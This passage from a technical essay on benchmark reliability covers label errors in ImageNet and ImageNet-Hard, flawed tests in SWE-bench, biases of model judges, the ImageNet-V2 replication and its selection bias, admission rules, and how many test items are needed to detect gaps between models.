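The five people tested had some advantages. All of them co-wrote the study, and three had helped decide which labels were correct. Shankar and colleagues made those three wait six months before training for the test, and persons D and E, who had seen none of the test photographs, matched or beat FixRes on both sets. But all five wrote the guide together and then reviewed the final answers, so they probably shared conventions that the models could not have learned. That could have raised the human accuracies on both sets, but it would not easily explain why they differed so little between the sets.

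The final review also shows why a set of acceptable answers needs updating. Until then, the experts had judged only answers that some model had given, so a person's unusual but correct answer would have counted as wrong. After reviewing the human answers, the experts left the labels of only 1,320 of the 2,000 photographs unchanged. They said they changed earlier labels because of what they had learned about the classes during their training. If an evolving benchmark used such a panel, its older versions would contain mistakes that the panel no longer made.

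### Later relabelling and ImageNet-Hard

Two later projects relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. ReaL (2020) asked people to accept or reject labels that models proposed, and ReImageNet (2026) had annotators draw a box around every noticeable object. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the official labels with both and found 15.7% wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet, so even careful relabelling leaves the error rate uncertain by several points. The two projects agreed on whether the official label was right for only 86% of the photographs.

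Guo then audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that an older image–text model called CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 crops. Selecting images this way keeps mislabelled ones along with difficult ones. About half of the images came from ImageNet, and Guo used thumbnails to match 5,646 of them to their originals. Of these, 5,464 had a clear answer in ReImageNet. For 32% of those, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

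The other half of ImageNet-Hard, which includes sketches and ObjectNet photographs, had not been independently relabelled. One volunteer labelled 200 of these images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143, and 41% of those had a wrong label. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 errors planted as a check. Correcting for missed errors raises the estimate to 57%, with an interval of 40% to 90%. Across the whole benchmark, Guo estimates that 36% of the labels are wrong, or 44% after the correction. ImageNet-Hard's creators had estimated 14.7%.

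The 32% figure is based on thousands of images and is much more reliable than the figures for the other half. An ObjectNet label also names the object the photographer posed, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be right but impossible to confirm from the picture.

The effect of the corrections on scores fits the formula above. When Guo added the correct labels but kept the official ones, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on the ImageNet half. When Guo accepted only objects that were actually in the picture, and left out images with no ImageNet object, the same model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had named the same absent objects as the official labels.

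With the corrected answers, the top-ten models moved by at most two places in the rankings. But the effective robustness of 22 image–text models on the ImageNet half rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points, so about a third of their apparent weakness came from the original labels.

### Program tests that reject correct answers

A program can check answers to coding problems. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code as it stood before the repair. The model's changes must pass one group of tests for the repaired behaviour and another for behaviour that already worked. The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so a correct solution that takes a different approach can fail them.

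OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that many of the tests in SWE-bench were too specific. To remove faulty problems, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

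In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. One problem is to improve the handling of type hints, but its tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked additional features. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

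The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A model can still pass some of the faulty problems if it memorized the names in the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to the project release that introduced a parameter the tests required.

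OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

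Some faults in SWE-bench Pro inflate scores, because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The best pass rate, 80.3%, is also higher than the share of sound tasks, which is between 66% and 73%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks on the lower estimate of how many are broken, and at least 42% on the higher. Subtracting the broken tasks from a model's possible total would therefore be a poor correction.

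OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people read these scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure is lower, but it appears to leave out tests that are too easy to pass.

### Models as judges

Many tasks, such as explaining or summarising, have no short answer to match and no test to run. Human graders are expensive, so designers often use a language model as the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 such judges, which cost between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens of input in April 2026 (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, judging 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost between $0.30 and $10.

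Norman and colleagues ran the judges on three collections of human-labelled comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, and agreed with the labels 84% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer was objectively correct, it ranked 20th and agreed 66% of the time. Validating it on chatbot preferences would have given a designer little warning of how it would perform when judging mathematics.

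Raw agreement can also flatter a judge, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, since two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa seems to include them.

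A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, but the position of an answer pushed its choices 12.5 points away from an even split. Organisers can reduce this bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders.

The main danger for evolving benchmarks is that the judge's accuracy changes with the inputs. Guo used two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong image labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The pair found 72% of the wrong labels on ImageNet photographs selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule, but only 40% on a sample from ImageNet-Hard's own ImageNet half. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that an older network had misclassified, they found one of roughly 14. The numbers are small, and the ImageNet-A comparison depends on a single annotator, but the drop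 is too large to ignore. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar failure for text, where judges with high published agreement did little better than chance on outputs unlike those used to validate them.

Keeping the same judge is therefore not enough, but replacing it brings a different problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped judges while keeping the judged answers fixed. Moving from the smallest to the largest of four Qwen3 models raised agreement with the labels from 46% to 68% on the LLMBar dataset but lowered it from 78% to 77% on PandaLM. An apparent upgrade to the judge can therefore change the scores on one part of a benchmark and barely affect another.

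Collecting several verdicts from one model improves accuracy little. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from the smallest judge, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge repeated its errors. Combining verdicts from different models also improved accuracy less than would be expected if their errors were independent.

Model judges may adapt to rule changes less well than people do. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites earlier research that casts doubt on whether judges follow instructions that differ from their training. If the bird benchmark adopted a new checklist, a model judge might keep accepting the old names. The organisers should record the judge's exact version and instructions, and have people label a random sample of every new benchmark version to check whether the judge still works.

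### When annotators genuinely disagree

Disagreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. Marsh tits and willow tits look nearly identical, and a distant photograph may not contain enough detail to separate them. Suppose that two birdwatchers say marsh tit and one says willow tit. The organisers could handle this in different ways:

- Under a majority label, "marsh tit" earns full credit and "willow tit" earns nothing.
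- With several accepted labels, both answers earn full credit, so the photograph no longer tests whether a classifier can separate the two species.
- With a distribution of labels, "marsh tit" earns two-thirds of a point and "willow tit" one-third. Even the best single answer then falls short of full marks.

A majority label is reasonable here, because the bird belongs to one species whatever the votes. Multiple labels are better for pictures with several true descriptions, such as ImageNet pictures that show both a desk and a laptop. A distribution of votes makes most sense for questions like whether a remark is offensive, where the spread of opinion is part of the answer. Collecting enough votes is expensive, though. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled test set of small images, has about 50 votes per image, and matching that would take 100,000 votes for each version of the bird benchmark. Three votes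 per image give only a crude estimate of the spread.

The choice affects many items in some benchmarks. For VQA v2, a set of questions about images, ten people answered each question and the most common answer became official. In Guo's sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had an official answer that fewer than half of the annotators had given. But VQA's own scoring gives full credit to any answer that at least three people gave. Organisers can change the scoring rule later and recompute the old versions only if they have stored every vote.

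### One label each, or several?

The bird benchmark uses 6,000 labels for 2,000 photographs. The same number of labels could cover 6,000 photographs with one label each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the second option is better for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate.

Their setting has two possible answers per item, such as gull or not gull. One classifier has accuracy p and the other p + ε, and each annotator is right with probability q, which is above one half. An item scores +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two classifiers agree. The better classifier wins if the total is positive. The average score per item is (2q − 1)ε, so noisy labels shrink the average measured difference between the classifiers without reversing it.

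Taking the majority of three labels per item raises label accuracy from q to 3q² − 2q³. This widens the expected gap between two classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is always below 1.5. Using single labels on three times as many items helps more, because it improves the ratio of signal to random noise by √3, or about 1.73. For example, suppose that the classifiers are 90% and 91% accurate, their errors are independent, and annotators are right 90% of the time. By a normal approximation, the chance of picking the better classifier is about 93% with 6,000 single labels and 85% with 2,000 majority labels.

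This calculation gives the intuition, while the full proof covers correlated errors and any odd number of labels, provided the budget is large enough. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception. They note that the result can fail when the label errors favour the worse classifier, when aggregation improves the labels mainly where that helps the better one, or when unlabelled items are expensive. Tissue slides from a new hospital, unlike bird photographs, might cost more than their labels.

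The bigger limitation for measuring robustness is that the theorem concerns comparisons, not accuracy itself. In the gull example, a classifier that is 90% accurate would score 82% against single labels and about 88% against majority labels. Either figure would mislead an agency that requires 90% accuracy in August, though the first would mislead it more. The theorem also assumes that annotators are better than chance on every item, so it does not apply to a species that most of them get wrong.

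The organisers could split the budget, collecting one label for each of 5,100 photographs and using the remaining 900 labels to have a panel of three re-examine 300 of those photographs, chosen at random. If the panel found 6% of the single labels wrong, the standard error of that estimate would be about 1.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the error rate between two quarters, but not a rise from 6% to 7%.

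## Rules for admitting examples

A benchmark's inclusion criteria can move a model's accuracy by more than ten points even when every admitted example has a correct label.

The best evidence for this comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing models on them. Trained people lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2.

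### Rebuilding two test sets

CIFAR-10's creators took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Paid students picked out the usable ones. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its search word and drew new images from the 25 most common words in each class, in the original proportions. The proportions matter because the words within a class differ widely, and the most common word in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber".

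One researcher took the students' role and chose about 9,000 candidate images. A second removed those that seemed unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. They then sampled from the rest and removed near-duplicates to get a new test set of 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr, the source of almost all the original validation photographs. They took pictures from just after the original collection ended in July 2012. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have relied on models trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidates, many of which had little to do with the class being searched for.

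Crowd workers then filtered the candidates. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and the definition of one class, and ticked every picture that contained an object of that class. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it, so a picture that nine out of ten workers ticked as a throne has a selection frequency of 0.9. The grids also contained pictures from the original validation set, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for old and new pictures.

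The researchers ran no classifier on the new images until they had finished choosing them, so the models' mistakes could not influence the choice.

### Three rules for one pool of photographs

ImageNet's creators admitted a picture when enough workers agreed on it, with a different threshold for each class, but did not publish the thresholds. Recht and colleagues therefore tried three rules. Each rule takes ten pictures per class from the same pool, 10,000 in total. The last column gives the average change in the models' accuracy compared with the original validation set, in percentage points.

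| Version | Rule | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Copy the spread of selection frequencies that each class has in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Take pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | Take the pictures with the highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers checked all three versions by hand and removed incorrect images, so label errors are unlikely to explain the differences in accuracy. The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and the small models designed to match it.

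Other researchers usually call the MatchedFrequency version ImageNet-V2. To build it, the team sorted each class's original photographs into five bins by selection frequency, then drew photographs from the new pool in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin. The team matched each class separately because some classes are much harder for workers than others. For example, many workers confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails.

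Hand review changed the scores too. In one round, the team noticed that about half of the new great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The original set had fewer of these, so they replaced some with images of live sharks. After 33 rounds of such corrections, one ResNet's accuracy on MatchedFrequency had risen by about four points. Replacing the shark images was reasonable, but another team following the same written procedure could have kept them.

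### Adaptivity, distribution and generalization gaps

On the new CIFAR-10 images, the models lost between 3 and 15 points. To find out where the lost accuracy had gone, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the population it came from, let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts, and let A be a model's accuracy. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

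(The original formula uses error rates, which reverses the signs.)

- The **adaptivity gap**, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which the old test set flatters a model because developers tuned models to it.
- The **distribution gap**, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new populations.
- The **generalization gap**, A(D′) − A(S′), is the luck of the draw in the new test set.

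Sampling error is too small to explain the ImageNet result. With 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the score, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

Separating the other two gaps is harder because nobody can measure A(D). A single model's drop from 76% to 63% could come from tuning, harder pictures or both. But comparing many models should reveal the effect of tuning. Later models benefited from more years of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had produced their gains, those gains would shrink on new images, and some later models would fall behind older ones.

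Neither happened. Of 67 ImageNet models, none moved more than five places in the ranking. Straight lines also fitted the accuracies well:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

On the ImageNet line, a model at 70% falls to 57.5% and a model at 80% falls to 68.6%. The difference between them grows from 10 points to 11.1, whereas heavy tuning to the original test set would have shrunk it. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to the distribution gap. The three ImageNet versions support this explanation, since changing only the admission rule produced drops of this size.

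A simple model of difficulty shows why harder pictures would give a slope above 1. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve, accuracy is

A = Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(σ² + 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the difficulties and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Now make the pictures harder, so that the value inside Φ falls by 0.35 for every classifier. A classifier at 80% drops to about 69%, and one at 60% drops to about 46%. The order stays the same, the better classifier loses less, and the slope between the two is about 1.1. Recht and colleagues offer this model only as one possible explanation, but it shows that their line needs no special robustness in the better classifiers.

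Several other explanations had little support. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, but removing them would lower a 93% score by only 0.6 points. Choosing new training settings to suit the new CIFAR-10 images raised one model's accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. The two CIFAR-10 test sets were also hard to tell apart. A network trained to do so was right at most 53.1% of the time, though it had only 3,200 training images.

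The argument does not rule out the possibility that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because that would leave the order and the slope unchanged. In their conference abstract, Recht and colleagues accordingly call the drops "likely not caused by adaptive overfitting". Settling the point would require unused images from the *original* collection, and the team knew of none.

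### How noisy votes made the new test harder

MatchedFrequency had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original set, 0.73 against 0.71, yet models did almost 12 points worse on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to matching on selection frequency.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would accept a picture. By chance, the estimate is too high for some pictures and too low for others. These errors average out to zero over repeated sets of ten votes on the same picture, but not across pictures chosen because of their votes.

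Suppose every picture is either clear or unclear, and workers accept a clear one 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures, so 80% of them are clear, compared with only 30% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. The probability that exactly eight out of ten workers accept a picture is 0.194 if it is clear and 0.121 if it is unclear.

| | ImageNet | Flickr pool |
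|---|---|---|
| Clear, with 8 votes out of 10 | 0.80 × 0.194 = 15.5% | 0.30 × 0.194 = 5.8% |
| Unclear, with 8 votes out of 10 | 0.20 × 0.121 = 2.4% | 0.70 × 0.121 = 8.5% |
| **Share of clear pictures among those with 8 votes** | **86%** | **41%** |

An ImageNet picture with eight votes is probably a clear one that by chance got slightly fewer votes than it usually would, while a Flickr picture with eight votes is more likely to be an unclear one that by chance got more. Replacing the first with the second keeps the recorded frequency at 0.8 but makes the test harder.

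If the organisers match every possible vote count in this way, only about 61% of the pictures in the new set are clear, compared with 80% in the old one. A classifier that is right on 90% of clear pictures and 60% of unclear ones would score 84% on the old set and about 78% on the new one, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture had not changed.

More votes reduce the bias but never remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work out a case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. With n workers per picture, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n/(n + α + β), and the unfiltered pool, with the remaining weight, where α and β set the shape of the pool's curve. If α and β are both 2, the pool's weight is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

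The original votes can't be used to detect the problem, because the researchers had already used them to match the two sets. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, with 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new set went from two points ahead to more than four points behind. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the second team paid more and required workers with good records. However, the workers saw old and new pictures mixed in the same grids, so the stricter conditions should have affected both sets about equally.

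Careful analysis of the 2019 votes supports the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture and set aside the other workers' votes. The chosen pictures had an average frequency of 0.71 in the votes used for matching, but 0.69 in the votes set aside. Using five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

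To correct the gap, the team tried three methods of estimating how models would do on ImageNet-V2 if its pictures had the same *true* selection frequencies as ImageNet's.

| Method | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Reweight the pictures by the 40 new votes | 5.7 |
| Also estimate the leftover bias by leaving out one vote at a time | 4.6 |
| Fit curves for the true frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency | 3.6 |

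They prefer the last estimate, 3.6 ± 1.5 points. It depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but even the crudest correction removes about half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may also be bias, because the correction does not account for the fact that two groups of workers, several years apart, had accepted ImageNet's pictures, while only one group had accepted the new ones.

This changes how to read the ImageNet result more than it contradicts it. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how such pictures got past a rule meant to keep them out. Far less of the drop is now evidence that classifiers fail on a faithful repeat of the original collection. The case against tuning as an explanation for the drop also becomes a little weaker, because the corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 0.92 is within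 that range and would mean that every ten points gained on the old test brought only about nine on new pictures.

Selection frequency measures how often crowd workers tick a picture in a grid of 48, often without special knowledge of the class. Someone who has studied the classes for weeks may easily name a picture that several workers passed over, which could explain why the trained people did equally well on both sets.

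### Admitting only unambiguous examples

A designer can also refuse any example on which people disagree. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) took this approach in a proposed contest between attackers and defenders. The defenders' classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer. An attacker won by finding a picture that a classifier got wrong with high confidence. Attackers could use any picture that was unambiguous to people, not just an existing picture with tiny changes. If ambiguous pictures were allowed, an attacker could submit a meaningless smear and claim that it was a bird.

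This rule makes each failure easy to interpret, since a doubtful label can't explain a confident mistake. It also replaces the mathematical limit used in earlier attacks with a standard that covers new angles, odd lighting and any other change an attacker might try.

A rule that admits only "unambiguous" examples has no fixed meaning until the designer says how many people must agree on the label. If the whole panel must agree, a picture that 90% of people would call a bird has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing a panel of three, but a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing a panel of ten. A larger panel makes the test easier because it excludes more borderline pictures.

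The bird benchmark requires two of its three birdwatchers to agree. To see what a stricter rule would do, suppose 80% of the candidate photographs are clear and 20% are difficult. Each birdwatcher correctly names the bird in 95% of the clear photographs and 60% of the difficult ones, and no two birdwatchers make the same mistake. The classifier is right on 95% of the clear photographs and 70% of the difficult ones.

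| Admission rule | Difficult photographs in the test set | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 20% | 90.0% |
| Two of three agree | 14% | 91.5% |
| All three agree | 6% | 93.5% |

Requiring three votes instead of two raises the score by two points, which is more than the sampling error of ±1.3 points on 2,000 photographs. If the organisers changed the rule between two versions of the benchmark, they might well report the increase as an improvement in the classifier.

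A strict rule also removes some kinds of picture more than others. Hardly anyone mistakes a bird for a bicycle, so the contest could require full agreement and still admit very strange pictures. With 200 species, the same requirement would remove many pictures of marsh tits and willow tits, the birds a conservation agency might want help identifying. Based on their work with ImageNet, Recht and colleagues suggest that designers consider using fewer classes with clearer boundaries, which would allow more varied poses, lighting and obstructions without making the labels doubtful.

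### Admitting examples by difficulty

Some organisers deliberately admit more hard examples, because good models have stopped making mistakes on the easy ones. The resulting accuracy no longer describes the original population. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, proposed in 2023 that testers report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Overall accuracy is then a weighted sum,

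A = Σₕ p(h) A(h),

where p(h) is the share of examples at difficulty h and A(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Admitting more hard examples changes p(h). If the new examples at each level are typical of that level, A(h) stays the same for a given model, and anyone who knows the original shares can calculate the accuracy on the original population.

Here are two invented classifiers on the bird benchmark. D's developers trained it on extra difficult photographs.

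| Difficulty | Share in original mix | Share in harder mix | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 40% | 98% | 94% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 60% | 74% |
| **Overall, original mix** | | | **92.6%** | **91.2%** |
| **Overall, harder mix** | | | **84.2%** | **86.8%** |

D is slightly worse on the photographs people upload, because its gain on rare hard cases does not make up for its losses on common easy ones. A team that reported only the harder mix would wrongly conclude that D was an improvement.

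Mehrbakhsh and colleagues looked for this pattern in small networks trained and tested on several image datasets. To build a harder dataset, they combined a random sample with the hardest examples from a reserve. In their CIFAR-10 illustration, overall accuracy is 77% with the original mix and 69% with the harder one. Accuracy fell because the test contained more hard images, even though training on such images had made the network better at them. The networks sometimes got worse at easy images, especially when the harder dataset contained few of them.

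The calculation needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model under test. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues use the average error of a group of other models on each example. If the benchmark has already become harder over time, they want those models to rely on techniques that predate the increase in difficulty. Otherwise the measure would depend on the same cycle of selection that the tester is trying to correct.

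The proposal has limits that a designer should check before relying on it:

- Hard examples must be typical of hard examples in general. If the organisers found theirs by searching for night photographs, accuracy on them says little about distant birds in daylight, even at the same average error. Collecting whatever a particular model gets wrong raises a similar problem, which a later section discusses.
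- Each level needs enough examples. With only 40 easy photographs, the standard error for a classifier that gets 98% of them right is 2.2 points, and the original mix gives that level 70% of the weight.
- Difficulty estimates contain noise. An example that all ten older models got wrong may be very hard or may only have been unlucky, just like a Flickr picture with eight votes. Selecting by estimated difficulty and then grouping by the same estimate therefore repeats the error in ImageNet-V2.

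Organisers can reduce the noise by using one group of older models to select the examples and another to measure their difficulty.

### Writing the rule so that someone else can follow it

Recht and colleagues had to match selection frequencies because they could not rerun ImageNet's own rule. The thresholds are missing, and the published account of how ImageNet's creators calculated them leaves out details such as the binning. The workers from 2010 to 2012 were also no longer available, so the old thresholds might have meant something different in 2018.

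An evolving benchmark can avoid most of this trouble if its organisers write down the whole procedure and apply it to each new pool, because they then have no old statistic to match. The votes are still noisy, but in the same way every time. For the bird benchmark, "at least two annotators agree" is therefore only part of an adequate rule.

| What the rule must state | The bird benchmark |
|---|---|
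| The exact question | "Which species on the list is this?", with no suggested answer |
| The number of votes and the agreement required | Three votes, of which two must match |
| What happens to the rest | The organisers discard the photograph but keep its votes on file |
| The limits of hand review | They may remove only photographs with no wild bird or with more than one species, and they log each removal |
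| What counts as a duplicate | The same bird in the same pose as in an earlier photograph, even if the cropping or colours differ |
| Order and stopping point | They examine uploads in random order until 2,000 have passed |
| The role of models | None |

The wording of the question affects which photographs are admitted. ImageNet's workers only had to confirm a suggested class, and a worker who sees the word "tusker" may accept an elephant that nobody would have called a tusker unprompted. Fewer photographs would pass if workers had to name the class without a suggestion.

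Organisers should also publish how many candidates they examined to reach 2,000. If the number rises from 2,200 in one quarter to 2,800 in the next, either the uploads have become harder to identify or the annotators have become less consistent. To find out which, organisers can mix old photographs into each new batch, as Recht and colleagues did, and check whether the annotators agree on them as often as before.

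Recht and colleagues recommend releasing the code for the whole process, since a paper can't record every choice. They also suggest keeping part of the original collection secret for several years. The bird benchmark's organisers could admit 4,000 photographs in the first quarter, divide them at random and publish only half. Both halves would then come from the same distribution. If a classifier with around 90% accuracy later scored more than about two points lower on the hidden half, the likely cause would be that it had been tuned to the published photographs or that they had leaked into its training data.

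## How many examples and how many versions

Organisers of an evolving benchmark have to choose how many versions to make and how many items to put in each. They usually have a fixed budget for labels, so more versions mean fewer items in each. The best balance depends mainly on how much a model's accuracy changes from one version to the next.

### The standard error of one accuracy

The standard error given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), comes from adding up variances. An item scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has variance p(1 − p), so the number of correct answers among n independent items has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of this.

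At 80% accuracy, √(0.8 × 0.2) is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. With 400 items the standard error is 40/√400 = 2 points, and with 10,000 items it is 0.4 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

### Comparing two models

If two models are scored on separate tests of the same size, both scores contain sampling error, and the standard error of the gap between them is about √2 times that of one score. Using the same test for both models cancels some of this error. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap, so the noise comes only from items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

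For example, if two classifiers were each about 80% accurate and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 32% of the photographs. If they found the same photographs difficult, that share might be only 16%. With 400 photographs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then √(0.16/400) = 2 percentage points instead of 2.8.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that 2 points would be typical here. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap was about equal to that of one model's accuracy. Using the same items for both models therefore halves the number of items needed.

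A measured gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gap is exactly that large, the measured gap falls short half the time. The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. The table applies this to two models scoring near 80%, in percentage points.

| Items | Standard error of one accuracy | Detectable gap, separate items | Detectable gap, same items |
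|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

To find the number of items for a chosen gap δ, designers can use a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Without its terms for models that answer differently each time, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω² / δ²,

where ω² is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the two models' scores. Miller's example requires 969 questions to detect a gap of three points, but it contains an arithmetic slip. Under the stated conditions ω² is 1/12, not 1/9, which gives 727 questions. Those conditions also suit models that report a probability for each answer. Right-or-wrong scores are noisier, and with 16% disagreement the formula gives about 1,400.

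Detecting small gaps between very good models takes even more items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A factor of around 12 seems more realistic. A gap ten times smaller would require a hundred times the items if the variance stayed the same, but the variance, p(1 − p) for accuracy p, is about eight times smaller at 98% than at 80%.

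Language models add another kind of noise because the same model can answer the same question differently on each run. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several answers per question. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if testers treat their scores as separate samples. The required gap falls to 8 points if testers compare the models problem by problem, and to 2 to 4 points if they also average repeated answers.

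Averaging repeated answers helps most when a model is inconsistent. Keller and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning questions on which language models scored about 83% on average. The models were less consistent on individual questions about logical fallacies than on questions about tables of data, so averaging would help more on the fallacy questions. It would not help with a bird classifier that always gives the same answer to the same photograph.

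### Why related items count for less

Ten questions about one passage give less information about a model than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the one passage may get all ten wrong. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when allowing for the shared passages. DROP was therefore about as informative for that model as 1,000 independent questions.

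Survey statisticians calculate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between sources. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. With 16 answers averaged for each problem, ρ was about 0.74, so a hundred problems made from ten templates were worth only about 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. The increase is larger than the design effect predicts because drawing 100 of the 250 available templates made those scores unusually stable.

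Sources matter much less in SWE-bench Verified, where ρ was only about 0.04 for the 12 code repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random tasks.

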